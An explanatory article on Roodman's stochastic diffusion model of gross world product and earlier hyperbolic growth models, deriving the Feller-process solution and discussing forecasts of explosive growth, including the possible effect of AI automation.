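# Stochastic diffusion models of gross world product and their forecasts of explosive growth

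## Accelerating world output and the case for adding randomness

Stochastic diffusion models of gross world product treat the size of the world economy as changing continuously over time, with a predictable component and random shocks. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted such a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with an expected growth rate that rises as the economy gets bigger. In the fitted model, output almost certainly becomes infinite at a finite date, with a median of 2047. Roodman grants that this seems crazy, but argues that an equation that fits so much of the past may still tell us something about the future.

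Over the long run, the growth rate of the world economy has risen about a hundredfold. Roodman built the model to check a much more modest forecast that leaves out this acceleration. The United Nations expects population growth to slow through this century. Income per head in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and countries that grew faster, such as Japan, slowed down once they had caught up. Together, these trends suggest that the world economy will grow by 2.5% a year or less.

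Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, here in billions of 1990 dollars. Roodman gets the early figures by multiplying estimates of population and income per head. The starting value of 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BCE, for example, is four million people times 400 dollars a year each. The growth rates and doubling times below follow from Roodman's figures.

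| Span | GWP at start | GWP at end | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1000 CE | 1.6 | 120 | 0.04% | about 1,770 years |
| 1000 to 1820 | 120 | 741 | 0.22% | about 310 years |
| 1820 to 1950 | 741 | 5,318 | 1.5% | about 46 years |
| 1950 to 2019 | 5,318 | 73,640 | 3.9% | about 18 years |

Averages over such long spans don't show how often growth stalled. In Roodman's series, GWP was 88 billion dollars in both 200 and 500 CE, and it fell from 198 billion in 1300 to 190 billion in 1400, a period that included the Black Death.

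### Growth that feeds on size

Exponential growth has a fixed percentage rate. If y is output and s is the growth rate, then

dy/dt = s·y

where dy/dt is the speed at which output changes. At 1% a year such a quantity doubles every 69 years, whether it is small or large. No single value of s comes close to matching all four rows of the table.

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises as the quantity grows. The simplest equation for it adds one exponent:

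dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is now s·y^B. The exponent B, the scale effect, is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to output. When output rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by about B percent of its previous value. With B = 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With B = 0.5, a doubling of output raises the growth rate by 41%. With B = 0, growth is exponential again.

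To solve it, gather the terms in y on one side, which gives y^−(1+B) dy = s dt, and integrate. Writing y₀ for output at time zero, the result is

y^−B = y₀^−B − s·B·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes. If B is above zero, it reaches zero at the time

t_c = y₀^−B / (s·B)

and y^−B can only be zero if y is infinite. The same solution in terms of the time remaining is y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B). Since s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, the wait until infinity equals one divided by B times that initial growth rate.

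Suppose an economy of size 1 initially grows at 1% a year, and B = 1. The solution then reduces to y = 1/(1 − t/100), and output becomes infinite after 100 years. Output reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75, 8 after 87.5 and 16 after 93.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before because the economy is twice as large when it begins and therefore grows twice as fast. The doubling times of 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 years and so on add up to 100, so infinitely many doublings fit into one century. An economy growing exponentially at 1% would reach only 2.7 in that time.

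With a weaker scale effect, output still becomes infinite in finite time, but later. If B = 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the first four doublings take about 59, 41, 29 and 21 years, each 0.71 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 200 years. In general, each doubling takes 2^−B times as long as the one before, so for any B above zero the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum.

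Superexponential growth appears as a straight line with slope −1/B when the logarithm of output is plotted against the logarithm of the time left until t_c. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language companion to the technical paper, includes this plot with t_c set to 2047. The points lie so near the line that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it. On the extended line, output multiplies by about sixty with every tenfold cut in the time remaining. It reaches 500 trillion dollars in 2037, 30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and 1.9 quintillion eleven months later.

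### Friday, 13 November 2026

Researchers first fitted this equation to population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) started from the mathematics of biological populations, where growth usually slows as numbers rise and members compete for food. That model suits fruit flies and bacteria. But people, they argued, can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species resembles one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then have a higher growth rate.

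Roodman explains why this reasoning leads away from exponential growth. If two groups each grow at 2% a year, their combined total does too, so an exponential model of the whole needs no interaction among its members. Once people copy one another's inventions or compete for the same land, the growth rate depends on how many people there are.

Von Foerster and his co-authors found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that they suspected of repeating another. They fitted the solution curve by least squares, choosing the parameters that minimized the total squared error. In the notation used here, their estimate of B was about 1.01, so the population growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. With that value, population always doubles in about half of the time left before the end date. They estimated that date as 2026.87, give or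 take 5.5 years, and the data typically deviated from the curve by 7%.

The decimal falls in mid-November. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the precision was a joke, given an error bound of ±5.5 years. Von Foerster's paper also jokes that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, had they known the formula. It runs the curve backwards to find a lone "Adam" some 200 billion years ago, which is far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. It also jokes that humanity's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

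The date has now passed, and TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts world population at about 8.3 billion. Three decades after publication, the formula was still close, giving 5.0 billion people for 1990, when Roodman's series has 5.3 billion. By the start of 2019 it gives 23 billion, against an actual 7.6 billion. Roodman notes that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. A series can thus stay close to a hyperbolic curve for decades after its growth rate has stopped rising.

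The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, so it would be unfair to treat it as simply a failed prophecy. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold births down to the level of deaths. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek throughout and thinks von Foerster expected some limit of this kind.

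The stated error of 5.5 years is suspect because it measures only the scatter of the data around a curve whose shape was assumed in advance. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a nearly identical curve to United Nations population figures up to 1998 and got an end date of 2078, with an exponent that corresponds to a B of about 0.53. With forty more years of data, from a different source, the date was half a century later and the scale effect was half as large. They also found that many quite different parameter values fitted almost equally well, and using a more elaborate method they settled on 2052, plus or minus ten years.

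### Kremer's regressions

A curve fitted to calendar dates also fails to account for past shocks. If a plague kills a third of Europe, the curve for the following century stays the same, which in effect requires population to return quickly to its old path. The alternative is to test the growth equation itself, one interval at a time.

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses population estimates reaching back a million years. Kremer reasoned that more people means more potential inventors, so the growth rate of population should be proportional to its level. He computed the average growth rate over each of the 37 intervals between successive estimates and regressed these rates on the population at the start of each interval. In this model, a population reduced by plague grows more slowly from its new, lower level.

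Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth, with a standard error of 0.03, and the constant term was indistinguishable from zero. If technology had advanced at a rate independent of population, the slope would have been zero and the constant positive. Kremer also estimated a nonlinear version with a free exponent, equivalent to B, and got 1.03 on the full series and 1.22 on data ending in 1960, before the worldwide fall in fertility. Random errors in the ancient figures probably make the link between population and growth look weaker than it was, because underestimating a population makes it look both smaller and faster-growing over the next interval.

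The intervals range from ten to 700,000 years. Average growth should be less noisy over long intervals than over short ones, so Kremer gave the long intervals more weight in some regressions. This changed the slope very little. Kremer acknowledges in a footnote that the weighting is only approximately right, because a shock in one period affects growth in the next.

Roodman starts from that difficulty. Nearly all the gaps in Kremer's data are multiples of five years, so one can take a model of five-year growth as the basic unit:

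growth over five years = s·y^B + δ + ε

Here y is the level at the start of the interval, δ is a constant rate of appreciation or depreciation, and ε is a random error with a mean of zero and a fixed variance, independent of all the other errors. Running the model twice gives one description of ten-year growth. When two observations lie ten years apart, however, the regression gives a different description, because it uses the same formula with a ten-year step and a single new error.

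For example, if output starts at 1, with B = 1 and δ = 0, and expected growth over the first five years is 10%, output without shocks reaches 1.10 after five years. Because output is now larger, it grows by 11% over the next five years, to 1.221. The ten-year formula gives 20% growth and an output of 1.20. A favourable shock of 30 percentage points in the first five years raises output at the halfway point to 1.40, after which it grows by 14% to 1.596. An unfavourable shock of the same size lowers output at the halfway point to 0.80, after which it grows by 8% to 0.864. Compared with the five-year model without shocks, the favourable shock adds 0.375 to final output and the unfavourable one subtracts 0.357. In the five-year model, early shocks grow with the economy, and favourable ones grow more. The ten-year formula leaves out this effect because its error is a single draw added at the end.

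The discrepancy is slight over a decade but can be large over centuries, because early luck raises the growth rate, which raises output, which raises the growth rate again. In a few possible histories, output may explode before the next observation. The true distribution of outcomes then has a fat upper tail, and Roodman objects that the regression replaces it with a thin-tailed error. Spacing the observations evenly would not solve the problem, which comes from treating growth within an interval as one step. There is no economic reason to make that step five years, or ten.

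Kremer was partly aware of this. When he kept only the evenly spaced observations, nearly all of them 200 years apart, the slope rose from 0.52 to 1.11. Over so long a period, the growth rate rises well above its starting value, but the regression uses only the population at the start. In an earlier version of the paper, Kremer had derived the correct predictions for uneven intervals without shocks, and he reported similar results. This weakens the objection as it applies to the smooth part of growth. The shocks remain a problem, and Kremer noted in a footnote that an explicitly stochastic model would bring further complications, because the variance of the errors would change the expected path of population.

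### Steps that shrink to nothing

The solution is to let the length of the step shrink towards zero. The model then describes growth from instant to instant, and accumulating that growth gives its implications for a decade or a millennium. This is especially useful for Roodman's data, in which the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are only nine years apart.

A process of this kind is a diffusion. Its general form is

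dY = (drift)·dt + (size of the noise)·dW

The capital Y indicates that output is random. The drift is the predictable part of its change at each instant, and for an accelerating economy it contains the term s·Y^(1+B). The last term is the noise. Its size may depend on the level of output, and its randomness comes from W, a Wiener process, which is the continuous-time version of a random walk.

A Wiener process starts at zero and moves without jumps. Its change over any period of t years is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t, and changes over separate periods are independent. The changes over two successive five-year periods each have a variance of 5, so their sum has a variance of 10, the same as the definition gives for a ten-year change. The distribution of output ten years ahead is therefore the same whether it is calculated in one step or by way of every possible value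 at year five.

A computer can simulate the model in short time steps, say a tenth of a year each. At each step, it calculates the change in output by multiplying the drift at the current level of output by the length of the step, then adding a random draw from a bell curve, scaled by the size of the noise and the square root of the step. It then repeats the calculation from the new level. Because each shock changes output, and the drift depends on output, a shock goes on affecting growth long after it happens, as Kremer said in his footnote that it must. Because the noise scales with the square root of time, over a period a hundred times as long, a constant drift moves output a hundred times as far, while the typical accumulated shock is only ten times as large. Shocks therefore matter less, relative to the trend, over longer periods.

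Stochastic calculus is the mathematics of the limit in which the steps become infinitely small. Kiyosi Itô did the most to develop it, in the middle of the twentieth century. Economists know it best from finance, where Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton used it in the early 1970s to price options on shares.

One complete run of a diffusion is called a path. Roodman generated twenty paths from the fitted model, all starting from a GWP of 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BCE. One goes to infinity by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. In the early one, Roodman imagines, somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and the breakthroughs snowballed. Roodman treats actual world history as one more path, the only one with data. No model could predict every turn in that history, but the equation and the starting point exactly determine the probability distribution over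 all paths, so one can calculate how likely each recorded value of GWP was, given the value before it.

Roodman had also hoped that randomness would soften the paradox of infinity by making explosion, in which output reaches infinity at a finite date, happen on some paths and not on others. Whether randomness does this depends on the drift and the size of the noise. Stochastic calculus does not determine either, and the case for an accelerating drift has to come from economics.

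## Why growth theory produces an accelerating equation

Technology differs from the other inputs to production in being nonrival, which means that any number of people can use it at once. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021) illustrates this with computers. A million workers need a million computers to have one each, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Doubling the factories, land, machines and workers should double output, since one could build a copy of everything next door and use the same designs. If the designs improve as well, output more than doubles.

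### Inputs that pay for their own growth

Roodman puts this into a model of the world economy with four inputs that can grow: technology (A), capital such as machines and buildings (K), population (P), and human capital, meaning education and skills (H). In the illustrative version, output is

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3

In this form, known as Cobb-Douglas, 1% more capital raises output by 0.3%, whatever the amounts of the other inputs. The exponents on K, P and H add up to 0.9 because natural resources, which Roodman holds fixed here, account for the remaining 0.1. Doubling capital, population and human capital raises output by 87%. If technology doubles as well, output rises by a factor of 3.7.

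All four inputs change according to the same rule. For any input X,

dX/dt = s·A^φ·Y + δ·X

The first term is reinvestment. Society invests some of its output in the input at a rate s, and the exponent φ determines whether better technology makes that investment more or less productive. The second term is depreciation, with δ below zero because machines wear out, people die and knowledge gets lost. Roodman chose the following values as an illustration and did not estimate them from data.

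| Input | Investment rate (s) | Effect of technology on investment (φ) | Depreciation per year (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.025 | −0.5 | −0.1% |
| Capital | 0.25 | 0 | −3% |
| Population | 0.2 | −0.1 | −2% |
| Human capital | 0.04 | 0.1 | −2% |

The −0.5 means that each technological advance makes the next one harder. The small values for population and human capital represent one explanation of the worldwide fall in fertility, in which better technology raises the demand for skills, so parents have fewer children and educate them more.

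This economy cannot grow at a constant positive rate. An input's growth rate is s·A^φ·Y/X + δ, so it stays constant only if X grows at the same rate as A^φ·Y. Suppose output grows by 1% a year. For the inputs' growth rates to stay constant, capital must also grow by 1%, technology by 0.67%, population by 0.93% and human capital by 1.07%. Under the production function, output would then grow by 0.67 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.93 + 1.07), or 1.57%, so growth cannot stay at 1%. The same happens at any other positive rate.

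Steady growth is possible only if this feedback ratio, here 1.57, is exactly 1. With these exponents, that requires a φ of exactly −9 for technology. The economy can also stand still, with reinvestment just replacing what depreciates in every input, but this balance is unstable when the feedback ratio is above 1. A small push upward can set off ever faster growth, while a small push downward can set off a decline in which reinvestment shrinks and no longer covers depreciation.

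The standard model of growth avoids the problem by making some inputs independent of output. Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed it in the 1950s, when economists wanted to explain the fairly stable growth of rich countries. In the textbook version, technology and population grow at fixed rates set outside the model, and only capital depends on output. If capital has an exponent of 0.3, the feedback ratio is just 0.3. An extra 1% of output leads to 1% more capital, which adds 0.3% to output, which leads to another 0.3% of capital, and so on until the effect dies out. Long-run growth is steady only because the growth rates of technology and population are assumed to be fixed. If each grows by 1% a year and labour has an exponent of 0.7, output growth settles at 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4%, whatever the saving rate.

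That may be a reasonable simplification over a few decades, but it is hard to defend over ten thousand years. For most of that time, food supply limited population, and people who barely had enough to eat could spare little for invention.

### Two almost identical economies

Roodman ran the four-input model twice, with population starting at 1 both times. Technology, capital and human capital all start at 0.03117 in the first run and at 0.03107, or 0.3% lower, in the second. In the first run, the economy stays nearly flat for a long time and then explodes around 1800. In the second, depreciation keeps the economy poor forever.

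The date of 1800 is not evidence for the model, because Roodman chose the higher starting value to produce it. But the runs show that a single, unchanging set of equations can generate a very long period of near-stasis followed by a sudden takeoff. They also show that a small difference in starting values may separate takeoff from decline. Both economies start close to the dividing line between the two outcomes, so they stay near the unstable balance for a long time before they diverge.

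The equations have no general closed-form solution, so the only way to find out whether and when an economy explodes is to simulate it. This would make the model very hard to fit to history even with good data on ancient technology and skills. Roodman therefore replaces the model with an equation for output alone, and uses random shocks to stand in for some of the behaviour it leaves out.

### From four inputs to one

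The replacement is easy to justify near an explosion. Every input both affects output and depends on it, so if one of these quantities goes to infinity, the others must do so at the same moment or collapse. Depreciation stops mattering because it removes a fixed percentage each year, while reinvestment adds an ever larger percentage. The growth rates of the inputs also settle into fixed proportions, after which output alone is enough to track the whole system.

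A simple case shows how this happens. Let A be technology and K all other inputs, with output Y equal to A·K. Ignore depreciation, set φ to zero, and choose units in which both investment rates are 1. A and K then always increase by the same amount, A·K, so the gap between them stays constant. Once both are much larger than that gap, each is roughly the square root of output. The growth rate of output is the sum of their growth rates, K + A, which is about 2·Y^0.5. This is the superexponential equation with a scale effect B of 0.5.

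The argument is much weaker for the distant past. For thousands of years population and income per person limited each other, as Malthus described. When income per person rose, population grew, and the larger population used up the gain. A model needs at least two variables to represent this, and Roodman acknowledges that a model of output alone may fail to reproduce both the long stasis and the recent takeoff.

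The reduction also gives B an economic meaning. In the rest of this section, φ refers only to technology, where it measures the returns to research. If society spends a fixed amount on research, the yearly gain in technology is proportional to A^φ. When φ is zero, a given budget always buys the same absolute gain. Roodman assumes that the inputs other than technology have constant returns, so that doubling them doubles output, and that technology's effects on investment in them cancel out. The link is then

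φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.552, which gives 1.104 − 0.906, or about 0.20. The standard error is 0.18, so the figure is close to what constant returns to research would imply.

The formula is approximate because it assumes that all inputs grow at the same rate near the explosion, which is exactly true only when φ is zero. Roodman also gives an exact solution for an economy without depreciation, which allows the rates to differ. For the case above, it implies φ = 2 − 1/B, or 0.19, close to the approximate value of 0.20. A more serious limitation is that nobody has measured research over twelve thousand years, so 0.20 is only what the returns to research would have to be if the multi-input model were correct. The standard error does not cover the possibility that the model is wrong.

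### If ideas are getting harder to find

Direct measurements from recent decades look much less favourable. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with the progress it produced in various industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Sustaining it takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the United States as a whole, productivity growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has risen steeply. Jones summarizes the national figures with an exponent of about 3, which means each time productivity doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes about eight times as many researchers.

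Part of the conflict with Roodman's estimate arises because Bloom and colleagues measured percentage gains in productivity, while φ describes absolute gains. With φ at 0.20, doubling technology raises the absolute gain from a given research budget by 15% but cuts the percentage gain by 43%. So ideas get harder to find in Roodman's model too, by Bloom and colleagues' measure. Growth still accelerates because a larger economy funds more research and has more of the other inputs to production.

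The rest of the conflict is real. Roodman reworked their national estimate for 1930 to 2015, adjusting research spending for consumer prices rather than skilled workers' wages, because the research inputs in Roodman's model are goods rather than people. This gave a φ of about −3, far below 0.20. That φ corresponds to a B of 0.15 by the approximate formula and 0.20 by the exact solution. With either value, projected output still reaches infinity, but from the same starting growth rate it would take 2.8 to 3.6 times as long as with a B of 0.552.

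No value of φ makes B zero or negative in either formula, but both formulas leave out fixed natural resources. When resources are included, a φ of −3 still allows explosion if the resource exponent is 0.1, as in Roodman's example, but not if it is above 0.25.

The value of −3 may also be too pessimistic. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research input had increased, and that the relationship between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth had stayed fairly steady. The decline in productivity growth came from the part not explained by patents. If other sources of growth have weakened, dividing total productivity growth by research effort makes research look less productive than it is. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, but their steady relationship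 with productivity growth makes it harder to argue that the increase comes from firms patenting more trivial inventions.

### Where the people come from

Jones offers a different explanation of steady growth, in which population is the ultimate source. In the simplest version, a fixed share of the population does research, and the growth rate of the stock of ideas is

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ · A^−β

where R is the number of researchers, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For this rate to stay constant, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β. If population grows at a rate n, ideas therefore grow at λn/β. Output per person is proportional to A^σ, where σ measures how much ideas matter for production, so income per person grows at λσn/β. If population stops growing, so in the long run does income.

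As in the Solow-Swan model, the steady growth comes from an input whose growth rate is set outside the model. Jones argues that population is the natural choice because people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. There is no comparable reason for ideas or capital to grow exponentially. Roodman calls the proposal sensible but points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed remarkably even.

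By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% annual growth in US income per person since 1950. A rising share of people in research contributes 0.7, education 0.5, a better allocation of workers and resources 0.3, and higher employment 0.2. Apart from population growth, none of these can continue forever, since people can't spend more than all their time in school and researchers can't outnumber the workforce. Jones and Roodman thus agree that the steady growth of the past two centuries may be temporary, but they differ on what could follow. In Jones's framework, with population growing at 1% a year, growth in income per person eventually falls to about 0.3%, and if population shrinks, living standards stagnate.

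Much of the disagreement is about whether more output still leads to more people. It did when food limited population, and Kremer's model accelerates for that reason. But worldwide fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, as incomes rose. In Roodman's illustrative values, better technology holds population back, but so weakly that population still goes to infinity along with everything else.

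Recalculating the feedback ratio with population growing at a fixed rate set outside the model shows how much this matters. The table uses Roodman's other illustrative values and two values for the returns to research.

| | φ = −0.5 | φ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Population depends on output | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Population grows at an outside rate | 1.29 | 0.86 |

Neither objection alone brings the ratio below 1, but the two together do. The feedback then dies out, and growth settles at a steady rate set by population, much as Jones describes. If human capital also stops responding to output, as Jones expects of schooling, the ratio falls to 0.97 even with φ at −0.5.

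These figures still depend on the assumption that money can buy more research without more researchers. In Jones's equation, people are the only input to research, so if a fixed share of the population does research, a society that gets richer without growing in population does no more of it. Machines that could do research would change this, because society could spend its output on more machines. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, which has been around 2% a year for 150 years.

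How fast growth would accelerate depends partly on the shape of the production function. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, enough of the other inputs can always make up for a shortage of one, which is why Roodman's four-input model can explode even with fixed natural resources. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) instead assumes that production consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Even unlimited output from most tasks leaves total output finite, because the scarcest tasks limit it. In the paper's simulations, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace in US business, growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

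## The equation with noise and how it is solved

Roodman's model extends the superexponential equation in two ways. It adds a rate of appreciation or depreciation that does not depend on the size of the economy, and it adds noise. In full, it is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. The first term in the brackets, s·Y^(1+B), is growth from reinvestment, and the second, δ·Y, is appreciation or depreciation at a fixed percentage rate. These two terms make up the drift. In the noise term, dW is the random step of the Wiener process, and σ sets the overall size of the shocks.

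Dividing by Y makes the equation easier to interpret:

dY/Y = (s·Y^B + δ)·dt + σ·Y^(B/2)·dW

The left-hand side is now the growth rate. Expected growth is s·Y^B + δ a year. The volatility of growth, meaning the standard deviation of the shocks over one year, is σ·Y^(B/2).

The preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950. Its estimates are s = 0.000147, B = 0.552, δ = −0.0000337 and σ = 0.00457. Most of the numbers in this section are calculated from these published estimates by simple arithmetic, and Roodman does not give the results in this form.

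### An unstable balance

Without noise, output stands still when reinvestment exactly offsets depreciation, so that s·Y^B = −δ. This happens at

Y* = (−δ/s)^(1/B)

With the preferred estimates, Y* is 0.069, or 69 million dollars a year. At the subsistence income of 400 dollars, that would support about 170,000 people.

The balance is unstable. At twice this output, reinvestment exceeds depreciation and the economy grows by 0.0016% a year. At half of it, the economy shrinks by 0.0011% a year, and the rate of decline approaches 0.0034% a year as output falls further. Without noise, the economy explodes if it starts above the balance point and declines if it starts below, as in the four-input model. Noise makes either outcome possible from any starting point, because a run of positive or negative shocks can push output past the balance point.

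The balance point is very uncertain. Its standard error is $425 million, about six times the estimate, and the standard error of δ is nearly four times δ. The data therefore do not establish that there is any depreciation. This matters little for recorded history, since output in 10,000 BCE was already 23 times the estimated balance point. By 2019, depreciation takes only 0.003 percentage points off an expected growth rate of 7.1%.

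That 7.1% depends only on the level of output. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model's growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold, and that recent growth rates have no direct effect on the forecast. He reports a median prediction of 7% growth for 2020, even with data up to 2019 included. In Roodman's series, output grew by 2.9% in 2019.

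### How large the shocks are

The square root in the noise term makes the noise proportional to the geometric mean of the two powers of output in the drift, Y and Y^(1+B). As a result, ignoring the tiny depreciation term, volatility rises with the square root of expected growth, so it doubles when expected growth quadruples.

| Year | GWP | Expected growth per year, before depreciation | Volatility of annual growth | Years to double at that growth rate |
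|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.019% | 0.52% | 3,640 |
| 1 CE | 78.4 | 0.16% | 1.5% | 420 |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.56% | 2.8% | 120 |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.7% | 4.9% | 41 |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 7.1% | 10.1% | 9.7 |

The last row implies that growth should fall between about −3% and 17% in two years out of three, a much wider range than in the annual figures since 1950.

Although the shocks get bigger, they get smaller relative to the trend. In 10,000 BCE, a typical one-year shock is 27 times as large as a year's expected growth. In 2019 it is only 1.4 times as large. But a year was a very short time in the ancient economy. A fairer comparison uses the time that output takes to double at the trend rate, which is T = ln 2/(s·Y^B). Over that time, the accumulated noise in the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of

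σ·Y^(B/2)·√T = σ·√(ln 2/s) ≈ 0.31

Output cancels out of the calculation, so the effect of noise over one doubling time is the same for an economy of any size. In the time output would ordinarily take to double, one standard deviation of good luck leaves it 37% above the doubled level, and one of bad luck leaves it 27% below. This holds whether the doubling takes 3,640 years, as in an ancient economy, or ten years, as in a modern one.

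Apart from depreciation, the equation is the same at every scale of output. Multiplying output by k and speeding up time by a factor of k^B leaves it unchanged, with the same s and σ. In the model, the modern economy therefore behaves like the ancient one, but about 375 times as fast.

This kind of noise resembles growth that comes from separate breakthroughs, which arrive independently and at random and each raise output by the same percentage. The mean and variance of growth would then both be proportional to how often breakthroughs arrive. The estimates would correspond to breakthroughs worth about 14% of output each (σ²/s), arriving every 750 years in 10,000 BCE and every two years in 2019. This is only an analogy, since a diffusion has no sudden jumps. Roodman chose this form of noise because it gives the equation an exact solution; he did not derive it from a theory of invention.

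### Turning infinity into zero

Solving the equation means finding the probability of every possible level of output at a later date, given today's level. Most equations of this type have no formula for these probabilities.

The quantity that falls in a straight line to zero when there is no noise or depreciation is also the key to the random version. Let

X = Y^(−B)

Because B is positive, X shrinks as the economy grows, and infinite output corresponds to X = 0. In the preferred fit, X falls from 0.77 in 10,000 BCE to 0.0021 in 2019, which is 99.7% of the way to zero.

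The next step is to find how X changes when Y changes. In ordinary calculus, a small change in X is the slope of the curve relating X to Y, multiplied by the change in Y. With random shocks, the curvature also matters, because it makes equal shocks up and down in Y raise X on average. Suppose B = 1, so that X = 1/Y, and Y starts at 1 and moves to 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average of Y is still 1, but X, which also started at 1, moves to 0.909 or 1.111, for an average of 1.01.

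This effect depends on the square of the shock. Ordinary calculus ignores squares because the square of a tiny step is far tinier still. A random shock over an instant dt, however, has a typical size of √dt, and its square is dt, the same order of magnitude as the drift. Itô's rule therefore has an extra term. Writing f(Y) for Y^(−B),

dX = f′(Y)·dY + ½·f″(Y)·(dY)²

Here f′(Y) = −B·Y^(−B−1) is the slope of the curve and f″(Y) = B·(B+1)·Y^(−B−2) is the rate at which the slope changes. In (dY)², only the square of the noise, σ²·Y^(2+B)·dt, is large enough to matter. We can now apply the rule to each part of the original equation separately.

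| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvestment | −B·Y^(−B−1) × s·Y^(1+B) | −B·s |
| Depreciation | −B·Y^(−B−1) × δ·Y | −B·δ·X |
| Noise | −B·Y^(−B−1) × σ·Y^(1+B/2) | −σ·B·√X |
| Itô's correction | ½·B·(B+1)·Y^(−B−2) × σ²·Y^(2+B) | ½·σ²·B·(B+1) |

The explosive reinvestment term has become a constant, and so has Itô's correction. The minus sign on the noise makes no difference, because positive and negative shocks are equally likely. Collecting the terms gives

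dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2aX)·dW

where

a = σ²·B²/2

b = −B·δ

c = −B·s + σ²·B·(B+1)/2

This is the Feller process, which William Feller solved in 1951. In the preferred fit, a is about 0.0000032, b is 0.000019 and c is −0.000072. The constant c pulls X towards zero at a steady rate. Itô's correction weakens that pull by about 11%. The term b·X, which comes from depreciation, pushes X away from zero. This term offsets about a fifth of the pull in 10,000 BCE, but by 2019 X is so small that the term is negligible.

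The noise also fades as X approaches zero, since it depends on √X. The time from 2019 to the explosion is therefore roughly X divided by the amount it falls each year. At 0.000072 a year, an X of 0.0021 reaches zero in about 28 years, which is why the median explosion year is 2047.

The last parameter, ν = c/a − 1, compares the constant pull with the strength of the noise. Its large negative value in the preferred fit, −23.8, means that the pull towards zero is strong. The model must also specify what happens when a path reaches zero. In the preferred fit, zero is an absorbing boundary, so the path stays there.

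### The distribution at a later date

The value of X after t years can be drawn from its exact distribution in two stages. The first stage picks a whole number m, which tends to be large if X starts far from zero or t is small. The second stage adds up m + 1 independent random waiting times, like the gaps between clicks of a Geiger counter. The new value of X is this sum multiplied by a scale factor that grows with t. The first stage may also produce no number, in which case X has already reached zero and output has exploded.

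A sum of k such waiting times follows a gamma distribution, whose density is

g(z; k) = e^(−z)·z^(k−1)/Γ(k)

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. To write the density of X compactly, first rescale the starting and final values:

τ = (1 − e^(−bt))/b

λ = X₀/(a·τ)

x = e^(−bt)·X/(a·τ)

X₀ is the starting value, and τ is the elapsed time with an adjustment for depreciation. Over a decade, τ differs from t by only about 0.01%. The density of x is then

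p(x) = Σ g(λ; m + 1 − ν)·g(x; m + 1)

with the sum running over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first factor is the probability of drawing m, and the second is the density of the sum of m + 1 waiting times. Added up over all m, the first factors come to slightly less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of explosion by time t. Since each value of X corresponds to exactly one value of Y, converting the result into a distribution for GWP takes only a rescaling.

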